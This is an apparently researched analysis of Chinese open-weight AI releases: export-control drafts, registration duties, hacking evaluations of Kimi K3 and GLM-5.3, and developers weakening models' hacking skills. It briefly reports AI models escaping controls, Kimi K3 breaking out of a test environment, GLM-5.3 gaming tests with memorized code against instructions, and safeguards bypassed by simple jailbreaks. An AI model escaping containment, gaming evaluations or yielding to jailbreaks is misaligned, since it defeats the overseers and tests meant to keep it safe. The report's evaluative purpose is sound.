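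For the next year or so, tighter chip controls would probably delay flagship models and leave them further behind the frontier, but developers would probably still publish the weights of most of them. A model that trails the frontier is harder to sell as a closed service, and other companies could host an open one for customers the developer could not reach. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, describes the chip rules and the barriers to distillation together as a short-term "total lockdown". The main risk to openness is that a start-up runs short of money for its next training run and keeps its flagship's weights private to raise more.

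Tighter chip controls may do less to keep models open over several years. Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors that they expect Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Once those chips can handle most customers' requests, a developer will no longer need foreign hosts to make up for a lack of capacity, though it may still want them for customers who don't trust a service run from China.

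## How the Chinese state can allow, condition or block a release

Chinese developers can publish their weights only as long as their government allows it. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest Chinese models, but they promised to approve open releases almost instantly. The proposal was apparently still a draft in early December, but developers must already register certain exports. There are no reports of officials refusing or delaying an open release.

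### From encouragement to a draft control list

The Chinese government has supported open source for years. In its five-year plan of March 2021, it encouraged companies to open their software source code. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, included support for open-source AI in its plan to spread AI through the economy.

By the first half of 2026 officials were also preparing controls, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports that, according to the post, officials had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers quoted in the post had compared an early version of the draft with the published one, and said officials had kept adjusting the technical details as the industry changed and had accepted several of the companies' suggestions.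 In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Those meetings may have been part of the same consultation.

On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but he also called for control over the technology. The speech does not settle whether he would let a company publish a model that officials considered dangerous.

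The Commerce Ministry made the same two points when it explained the new controls in October. In its question-and-answer statement, it said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but also to encourage open source and sharing.

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed the controls in Announcement 48 on 16 October. The announcement would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that they could export only with a licence.

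China has had this catalogue since 2001. Companies can freely export technologies that are not on it, but they must register the contracts, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*. In 2020 the government added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The addition gave Beijing a way to block the sale.

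### The registration duty already in force

The ministries accepted comments on the draft until 15 November and had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. A 20 November briefing from the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), still describes the list as a proposal. But it also describes the comment deadline as upcoming, so the firm may have written it earlier.

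The proposed bans and licences will not apply until a final catalogue takes effect. Until then, Announcement 48 requires anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list to register first on the Commerce Ministry's online platform. This requirement began on the day the announcement was published, and it also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

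A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, if it licenses technology in China for use abroad, or if a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or controller. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company has to give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the export's expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). According to ChinaTalk, the form also covers the circumstances of exports made without a contract.

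Registering an export is a much lighter duty than getting a licence for it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that registration lets the government see what companies are exporting and guard against risks, but does not mean that the technology is already restricted. The ministry's statement describes no procedure for refusing a registration. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the government required companies to register exports of technologies that were only on a draft list.

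### Which models the draft would cover

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any of three tests. Core technology includes the model's weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster.

A model meets the compute test if its training used at least 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk notes that the same figure was in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is in California's SB 53. The largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth as much. By the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each token, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

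The size test of at least 2 trillion parameters affects far more models today. Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet it, and so would Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not. Alibaba said in September it planned to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If its rivals do the same, the size test will soon cover most Chinese flagships. A developer could avoid the test by building a model just under the limit, but the model might perform worse.

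A model meets the ranking test if it is among the global top ten at the time of export. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking can come from any mainstream testing organisation or large platform, in China or abroad, and can measure overall performance, a particular skill, safety, training efficiency or usage. A fairly weak model could therefore qualify because it is popular. The ministries have not named the organisations whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree. A new model has no users and often no independent scores, so its developer may not know on launch day whether it meets the test.

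A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes the draft as restricting models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data rule as a separate entry, which would restrict many more models. Their account is more likely to be right because they discuss the draft in more detail.

The draft's rules on data use China's system for classifying sensitive information. They would ban the export of a large model that a company had trained on core data, the most sensitive category, and offered as a service. If the company had used important data instead, the export would require a licence. The cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these rules could apply to a model's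 weights even if the data never left China.

Important data would not count if the public could lawfully obtain it. A company could also use other important data, up to 0.1% of the total, if the data had not substantially improved the ability to develop core technologies in its field, the company had taken security measures, and the model did not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 32 trillion tokens could contain up to 32 billion tokens of important data. But a model with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence anyway because of its size.

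The core data rule comes closest in the draft to an outright block on open release, because the technologies it covers are prohibited and automatic licensing is available only for restricted ones. It may have little effect on flagship models, though, because developers can train a general chatbot mostly on public text and code. The ban probably matters more for specialised models built for government or industry.

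### Which ways of delivering a model would need permission

According to the ministry's statement, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Offering a model through an API does not move its weights, so the controls would not apply, however capable the model was. A developer that put the weights on a server in Germany would be exporting them, even if it owned the server.

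Technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper, would be exempt. A developer that wanted to release restricted technology openly for the first time could get an automatic licence. The ministry says companies could then export almost as soon as they had reported the export. Under China's existing regulations on technology exports, officials have 30 working days, or about six weeks, to decide on an ordinary application. That is much longer than the 12 days Moonshot waited before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

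| Way of delivering a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| "Lightweight" version on the user's own device | Outside the controls, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with automatic licensing available |
| Weights given privately to a foreign customer | An export, with no simplified licence mentioned |
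| First open release of the weights | An export, with automatic licensing promised |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

The API exclusion gives developers a new reason to keep their best models closed. Alibaba can sell access to Qwen4-Max around the world without an export licence, but it would need one to publish the weights. An automatic licence might take only a few hours of paperwork. A slower or less certain process could lead an undecided company to keep its model closed.

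The draft also makes private deals with foreign cloud companies a less attractive alternative to open release. The ministry does not list private licensing among the cases that qualify for automatic licences, so Moonshot might need an ordinary licence to supply a model to Amazon but only an automatic one to release the same model openly.

Chinese developers that rent servers abroad, as many do, might not qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry mentions such licences for a company's "own" cloud and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves.

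### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Announcement 48 and published the weights on 4 November, while the ministries were still accepting comments. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test.

It may also meet the ranking test. Moonshot reported that it beat the leading American models on five benchmarks, according to Metro Libre. It scored 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7%. But the ranking test relies on public evaluations by testing organisations and platforms, so a developer's own results may not count.

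Moonshot's API sales would fall outside the controls, but publishing the weights was almost certainly an export. Moonshot put them on Hugging Face, an American site, where people outside China could download them. The ministry also offers automatic licences for technology exports made through open-sourcing, which would make no sense if open-sourcing were not an export.

The exemption covers technology that has already entered the public domain. The more natural reading is that a developer needs permission to publish weights for the first time, while people who later copy or share the files do not. Moonshot might argue that the weights became exempt as soon as they were public, but they were not in the public domain before the upload. If publishing a model were enough to exempt it, no open release would ever need an automatic licence.

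On this reading, the exemption safely covers Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July. It now also covers the published weights of K3.1 Pro, but not anything Moonshot kept back, such as the training code or the version that is better at hacking. A future Kimi K4 would need a licence if the final catalogue kept the same tests.

Moonshot did not need a licence in November because the catalogue was still a draft. It is less clear whether Moonshot had to register the release. Companies must register when they license technology for use abroad, and Moonshot's public licence lets people abroad use its model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register, though the example appears to be the firm's own and not the ministry's. But the registration form has fields for a recipient and a destination, and an open release has no particular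 recipient or destination. ChinaTalk thinks the question about exports without a contract may refer to open releases.

MiniMax apparently thought that the registration rules covered open releases. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, citing Reuters, reports that the company said on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. MiniMax would have had little reason to register forthcoming models if it had been sure that the public-domain exemption applied to them, although it may simply have been cautious.

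Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek had registered too. None of its published models has 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because one of them ranked in a global top ten, because it was preparing to release V4.1 Pro, or just to be safe. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) points out that the state media post names no model versions or authorisation documents, so the reason remains unclear.

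Some English-language reports claimed more about these registrations than the evidence supports. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, for example, describes them as state approval. According to the post, as quoted in The Business Times, the companies completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing and overseas use. Officials may have done little more than accept a form. But the post shows that registration can be quick, since it appeared only six days after the duty to register began.

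There is no public report on whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro. The day after the model's launch, the Russian business site Inc. Russia wrote that nobody knew whether the new rules would apply to its weights. Moonshot nevertheless seemed confident enough to announce the weights' release date at the launch, as Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports, and it met that date. Either it registered without trouble or it decided it did not have to, and officials did not stop it.

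### What lawyers leave unsettled

Akin says that the list of technologies and the range of activities that companies must register are both unsettled, and that the ministry has not released all the details of the simplified procedures. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on those procedures before the final rules take effect.

It is unclear whether officials could refuse an automatic licence or attach conditions to it. Export licences often limit who may use a technology and for what purpose, but nobody can enforce such limits on weights that anyone can download. To put conditions on an open release, officials would have to ask the developer to change the model or delay its release.

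The ministry also leaves unclear how open a release has to be. It offers favourable treatment for "open source" technology and technology in the "public domain", without saying whether it uses either term strictly. Moonshot's licence, for example, sets conditions for large hosts. The ministry probably means to include such releases, because Chinese officials use "open source" loosely. Under a stricter definition, DeepSeek's MIT licence would be safer than Moonshot's or Alibaba's.

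Moonshot's agreements with foreign hosts fit the registration duty better than an open release does, because they license technology to a particular foreign company. But if the weights are already public and exempt, Moonshot may have nothing to register unless it also gives the host private software or technical help.

The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists as one open question whether a minority investment counts as a change of control. The answer could matter to developers that want foreign shareholders, even if they never sell the whole company.

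### Three readings of the draft

Some observers think the draft would mainly make Chinese AI companies less open and slow their growth abroad. The Straits Times predicts that limits on exporting very large models will hamper development, since laboratories keep building bigger ones. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told the newspaper that the draft was "more than routine maintenance". The tests partly support this view, because they pick out only the strongest models.

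But the draft has not visibly slowed open releases so far. ChinaTalk noted that developers had an incentive to publish large models before the rules became final, because the exemption would then protect them. If developers had expected the rules to seriously restrict releases, they would probably have hurried. But Moonshot waited about as long with K3.1 Pro as it had with K3, and Alibaba did not publish Qwen4-Max. The draft is also a poor explanation for Alibaba's decision, which followed the company's usual practice and came just after Moonshot published a larger model under the same rules.

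ChinaTalk sees the registration duty as a way for Beijing to collect better information before deciding what to license. The ministry similarly says it wants to understand companies' export needs, manage exports more scientifically and prevent risks. On this view, the government wants to be able to restrict open weights but has not decided to do so. It will know about the strongest releases in advance and have a licensing procedure ready if it decides to restrict them.

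Others think the government mainly wants to protect Chinese know-how and will leave open releases alone. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 compares the listed technologies to family assets that China has only recently become rich enough to worry about losing. It argues that the government wants to stop companies from transferring whole platforms and their ownership abroad, not to end ordinary licensing and cooperation. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, Chinese analysts similarly say that China needs to prevent the outflow of core technologies but that companies can still export restricted ones if they follow the rules. Omdia analyst Lian Jye Su told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements for AI and other technologies (KSAT, *China moves to curb tech exports,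 including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026).

On this reading, a private transfer of weights could be harder than an open release because it gives one foreign company an advantage over everyone else, including other Chinese firms. An open release lets Chinese companies use the model too, and it gives China influence abroad.

The ministries must have other reasons besides protecting know-how. They promised automatic licences for open releases, even though publishing weights gives away much of what the developer has learned. If they did not care about these releases, they could have exempted them completely, but the licences still require the developer to report the release. They have also listed tools for writing malicious code and finding software flaws, so they are worried about misuse as well as competition.

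The evidence best supports reading the draft as a register that keeps the government's options open. This explains why officials allowed the release of K3.1 Pro while preparing rules that would cover a model of its size. It is also compatible with a desire to protect know-how, which may be the main reason for controlling private transfers. The draft could still hold back releases if the ministries removed open-sourcing from the cases that qualify for automatic licences, or if they reviewed applications for "automatic" licences slowly. They have already said they will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops.

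### Pressure without a written rule

Officials can also influence a release informally. Chinese AI companies are already subject to content controls and licensing, and they need the government's goodwill in many other matters. If an official asked a developer to hold back a model, the developer would probably comply, and the public might never hear about it. The lack of any publicly known case of officials blocking a release is therefore only weak evidence that they have never intervened.

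The Chinese state can put pressure on AI developers through its control over foreign investment. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and that a security review led by China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then forced the companies to undo it. Under Announcement 48, a company planning a similar sale would have to register it and might later need an export licence.

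The government can also restrict travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such restrictions remind a company's founders and senior staff how much they depend on official approval, though they do not stop anyone from uploading weights.

The American government has also intervened in access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restrictions, KSAT reports. Chinese officials could not restrict access to a model this way once its weights were public. They would have to step in before the release, and the registration duty makes that easier by requiring developers to tell them first.

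## Dangerous capabilities as a reason to withhold or weaken a model

Publishing an ordinary model mostly risks the developer's own money. But if a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, other people bear much of the risk, and the developer or its government may want to withhold it even if publishing it would be profitable. In autumn 2026, Moonshot and Tencent responded to this danger by training their models to be worse at hacking, while still planning to publish the weights.

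### Why open weights raise the stakes

Nobody can recall published weights or filter how people use them, so a developer has to judge a model's dangers before many outsiders have tried it. The developer of a closed model can still add filters or withdraw the model if it discovers a danger after release. Axios reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

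Outsiders may also make a model more dangerous after its weights are published. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. By Z.ai's own figures, further training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Another group with enough skill and computing power could try the same with any published model.

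China's own networks are at risk too. Z.ai says its models have found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used Apache projects, which run on servers in both China and America. When a Chinese developer publishes a model that can exploit such flaws, China's adversaries and criminals can use it too.

Open weights also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models hindered its work. This argument is weaker for biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, while a vaccine against a new pathogen would take much longer.

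### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published their preliminary results, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights. The institutes compared K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model most capable of hacking, and with the leading American closed models, whose external safeguards they switched off to measure the models' full capabilities.

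Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a test called ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash to running any code an attacker chooses on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

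The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A real attack would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders, was deliberately built with a route through it, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. But an attacker can try many times. If K3's true success rate on such a network were one in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

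The results for K3 are less certain than those for other models because the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests the institutes could run. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular is consistent with that estimate. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model of any kind could do at the end of 2025. K3 still failed Irregular's hardest tests, which involve searching real software for unknown flaws.

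### Reports of misuse

Attackers already use Chinese open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Axios reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but does not say whose models the agents used.

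These reports show that the threat is real, but not how much the models added to it. Hackers attacked organisations in many countries long before they had language models, and some may now use DeepSeek only to save time. Closing the weights might not have stopped them, because DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models, but it would have given DeepSeek a chance to notice the attackers and cut them off.

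### Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company said the model's hacking ability improved faster than expected. Z.ai used the two weeks before publishing the weights to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

It also used its models to look for flaws that defenders could fix before attackers found them. With Chinese security teams, it identified 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and set up a public register to track them. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it had publicly disclosed only 53. It was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects, many of which may not have had time to fix them before the weights came out.

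The review had little visible effect on what the published model would do for an attacker. Irregular tested the official weights on 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

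Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing open models are unsafe. But Irregular's results support Anthropic's finding about the safeguards, and CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

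Other comparisons show a wider gap. The later Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai figures reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, while Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | Source |
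|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 54% (Z.ai's figure) | 78% (Mythos 5) | UK AISI / CAISI, eWeek |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Irregular's attack scenarios completed | None | At least 1 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) | Irregular, The Straits Times |

Some tests may overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, which could reveal where the original had been changed. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw could not rely on this shortcut. However, the shortcut doesn't explain the model's success in the multi-stage attacks.

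*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's delay gave defenders a short head start, after which anyone could download the model under the MIT licence.

### Training models to be worse at hacking

Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability during training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the company found hacking material in the text it used for mid-training, a stage between the first general training and the final tuning, and in the tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding exercises.

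The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but Constantin reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33.3%. K3.1 Pro is therefore still far better at hacking than K3, since the cuts removed fewer than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points it would otherwise have gained.

The reduction was probably small because hacking and programming require many of the same skills. A model that can understand a large program, find its mistakes and write code to test them already has much of what it needs to attack that program. Moonshot could have removed more of the model's hacking ability, but that might have harmed the coding skills that customers pay for, and it would have made the model less useful to defenders, who need to find the same flaws.

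Moonshot said only that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. By its own figures it met that aim, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which people could already download, scored 85.7% on the same test. The release may therefore have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

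But Moonshot's rule allows more dangerous models to be published as the frontier advances. If a competitor launches a better hacking model, Moonshot can publish a better one too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, recommends a stricter approach: developers should release weights only after showing that this is safe, and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. Moonshot's rule is easy to follow for a developer that is behind, but a developer whose model led the world in hacking would have to make it weaker at hacking than its closest rival's or keep the weights private.

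Removing training material should be harder to undo than a refusal, because a model that refuses to help with an attack still has the ability to do so. To restore what Moonshot left out, someone would have to collect suitable training tasks and pay to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which a well-funded group could still do. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no method could eliminate the risk completely.

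Nobody outside Moonshot had verified its figures when it announced them. Outsiders have been able to test the published model since 4 November, but they can't compare it with the unrestricted version, which Moonshot has not released. Moonshot's own figures are therefore still the only evidence for the size of the reduction.

Tencent has made a similar claim with fewer details. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista in The Straits Times, reports that Tencent had filtered out material on building exploits, taking programs apart to see how they work, and testing systems by breaking into them. The article also says Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, and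 found that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

Without scores or an unrestricted version for comparison, it is impossible to say how much Tencent's filtering achieved. A weak result on hacking tests could mean that the filtering worked or that the model was not very capable anyway. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

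Weakening a model restricts the public much less than withholding it. Researchers and companies can still download nearly everything the developer has made, but so can attackers, whereas withholding the weights denies them to both groups. Alibaba has apparently done both. Ding and Anderson include it among the companies whose recent models have weaker offensive skills, and it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. But Alibaba usually withheld its flagship's weights anyway, so the decision is poor evidence that Chinese developers are closing their flagships because of safety concerns.

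### What might lead Beijing to clamp down

In August 2026 Webster asked why Chinese officials had not stopped open releases and what might change their minds. He expected them to step in only if they saw a security risk that they could not reduce in other ways and that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster doubts the common assumption that the Communist Party will eventually fear open models because dissidents could use them without censorship. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whatever software wrote them. Developers also train some political limits into the weights, and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. Hardware is less of a barrier than this suggests, because a small model that runs on a laptop is good enough to write political leaflets. But the government's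 control over platforms is a strong reason to doubt that open weights threaten its rule, and the government has allowed such releases for years.

Webster considers a clampdown over cyberattacks entirely possible. A hacker could use a Chinese model against Chinese targets, or to cause a disaster abroad that other countries blamed on China. He compares the possible damage to China's reputation with the damage from accusations over the Covid pandemic. But he also gives reasons why a more capable model might not be enough to prompt a clampdown. China was already vulnerable to foreign spies, and the American government does not need a Chinese model to attack it. Other attackers would need skill and computing power as well as the model. A release would matter most to a group that had both, wanted to attack China, and lacked only a better model.

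Webster asked what would happen if a Chinese open model became as capable as Mythos. GLM-5.3 provided a partial answer less than two weeks later. It came close to Mythos by Anthropic's measure, and officials did not stop Z.ai from publishing it. This supports his view that capability alone may not lead to a ban, although officials may not have realized how capable the model was, since CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments only after the weights were out.

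Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego was more inclined to expect a change. He told the South China Morning Post in July that China might make "the same calculation as the US" and find open models too dangerous to release as their cyber and biological risks approached those of Mythos (Shen, 2026). The Chinese government has since moved partly in that direction. Its October draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious software, but it promises easy approval for open releases of general models.

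That draft partly supports *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), which argued in August that Beijing was moving towards a system in which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The draft does treat the strongest models differently, but an automatic licence is a weak form of security review. The draft's size test would also miss GLM-5.3, which has only 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though officials could still catch such a model through the ranking test.

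The government may want to restrict hacking ability for strategic reasons as well as for safety. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards such ability as a strategic asset. If he is right, officials might want to keep a very capable model for China's own use even if they were not worried about criminals. They would then have less reason to accept the release of a weakened version as a compromise, unless the developer could remove nearly all of its hacking ability.

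Biological or chemical weapons could also prompt restrictions. Webster thinks that a demonstration, even in a laboratory, could alarm China's leaders enough to impose new controls. But they might require developers to leave dangerous information out of the training data instead of banning open releases. Developers might find this easier to accept than a similar rule for hacking, because most paying customers want a model that can program and few need one that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. There is little public evidence on how close Chinese models are to providing such help. Tencent reported no meaningful risk from Hy4, but its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said the same month that models' biological abilities would soon be advanced enough to do harm.

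Webster's last hypothesis is that Chinese officials feel they have time because China is behind the United States. If advanced models cause an unexpected disaster, it will probably happen first with an American model, and they could then block the next open releases or require changes to them. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases while allowing others.

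This explanation fits the events of 2026 fairly well. Over the summer, American companies reported that their models had escaped controls and attacked other organisations' websites. By the autumn, Chinese companies were reducing their models' hacking skills and the government had proposed export controls. The sequence doesn't prove that the American incidents led to the Chinese measures, since Chinese models were also becoming more capable and Kimi K3 had broken out of an AISI test environment.

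As Chinese developers catch up, officials in China will have less warning of the dangers a new model poses. With a lag of six months, they can see what an American model does in the world before a Chinese company publishes something similar. With a lag of four months they have less time, and if a Chinese model takes the lead, they will have no earlier example to learn from. They would then have to rely on tests before release, and the weights could not be recalled if those tests missed a danger.

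## Forecasts and the signs that would change them

Nobody seems to have published a probability that Chinese developers will still be releasing the weights of their flagship models in a year or two, and no expert panel appears to have considered the question. Prediction platforms have run markets on related questions, and analysts have made many predictions, mostly without numbers. Predictions that Chinese openness would end soon have mostly been wrong so far, although some were right about particular firms.

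### Forecasts and their results

The most precise prediction of closure came from Dean W. Ball, who now works at OpenAI. Around March 2025 he wrote of DeepSeek's publishing its frontier models, "I give it 12 months, max." Manifold hosted a play-money market on the question, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*. It would resolve yes if DeepSeek launched its best model between March 2025 and March 2027 and published the weights within three months, provided that the model was near the frontier or clearly better than earlier open ones. It would resolve no if DeepSeek launched its best model and withheld the weights for longer.

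The market resolved yes on 13 June 2025, probably because DeepSeek had updated R1 two weeks earlier. That result did not test Ball's prediction, which allowed DeepSeek up to a year of further releases. The market's creator admitted an "off by one" error and opened a second market with the dates shifted by a year. Ball's prediction was tested in April 2026, when DeepSeek published V4 Pro a month after the 12 months had ended.

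Other forecasts are less informative about China because they cover open models from any country. A yes would be compatible with most Chinese firms closing their flagships. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether such a model would exist on 1 January of several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. In February 2026, a market on Manifold gave an 86% chance that some open model would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by the end of the year. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably done so by June.

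Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the longest series of predictions. He called continued openness the "safe assumption" in *On China's open source AI trajectory* (autumn 2025), because open models were already winning China influence abroad when its government first took a serious interest in AI. He also expected Chinese open models to stay ahead of American ones through 2026, and they have.

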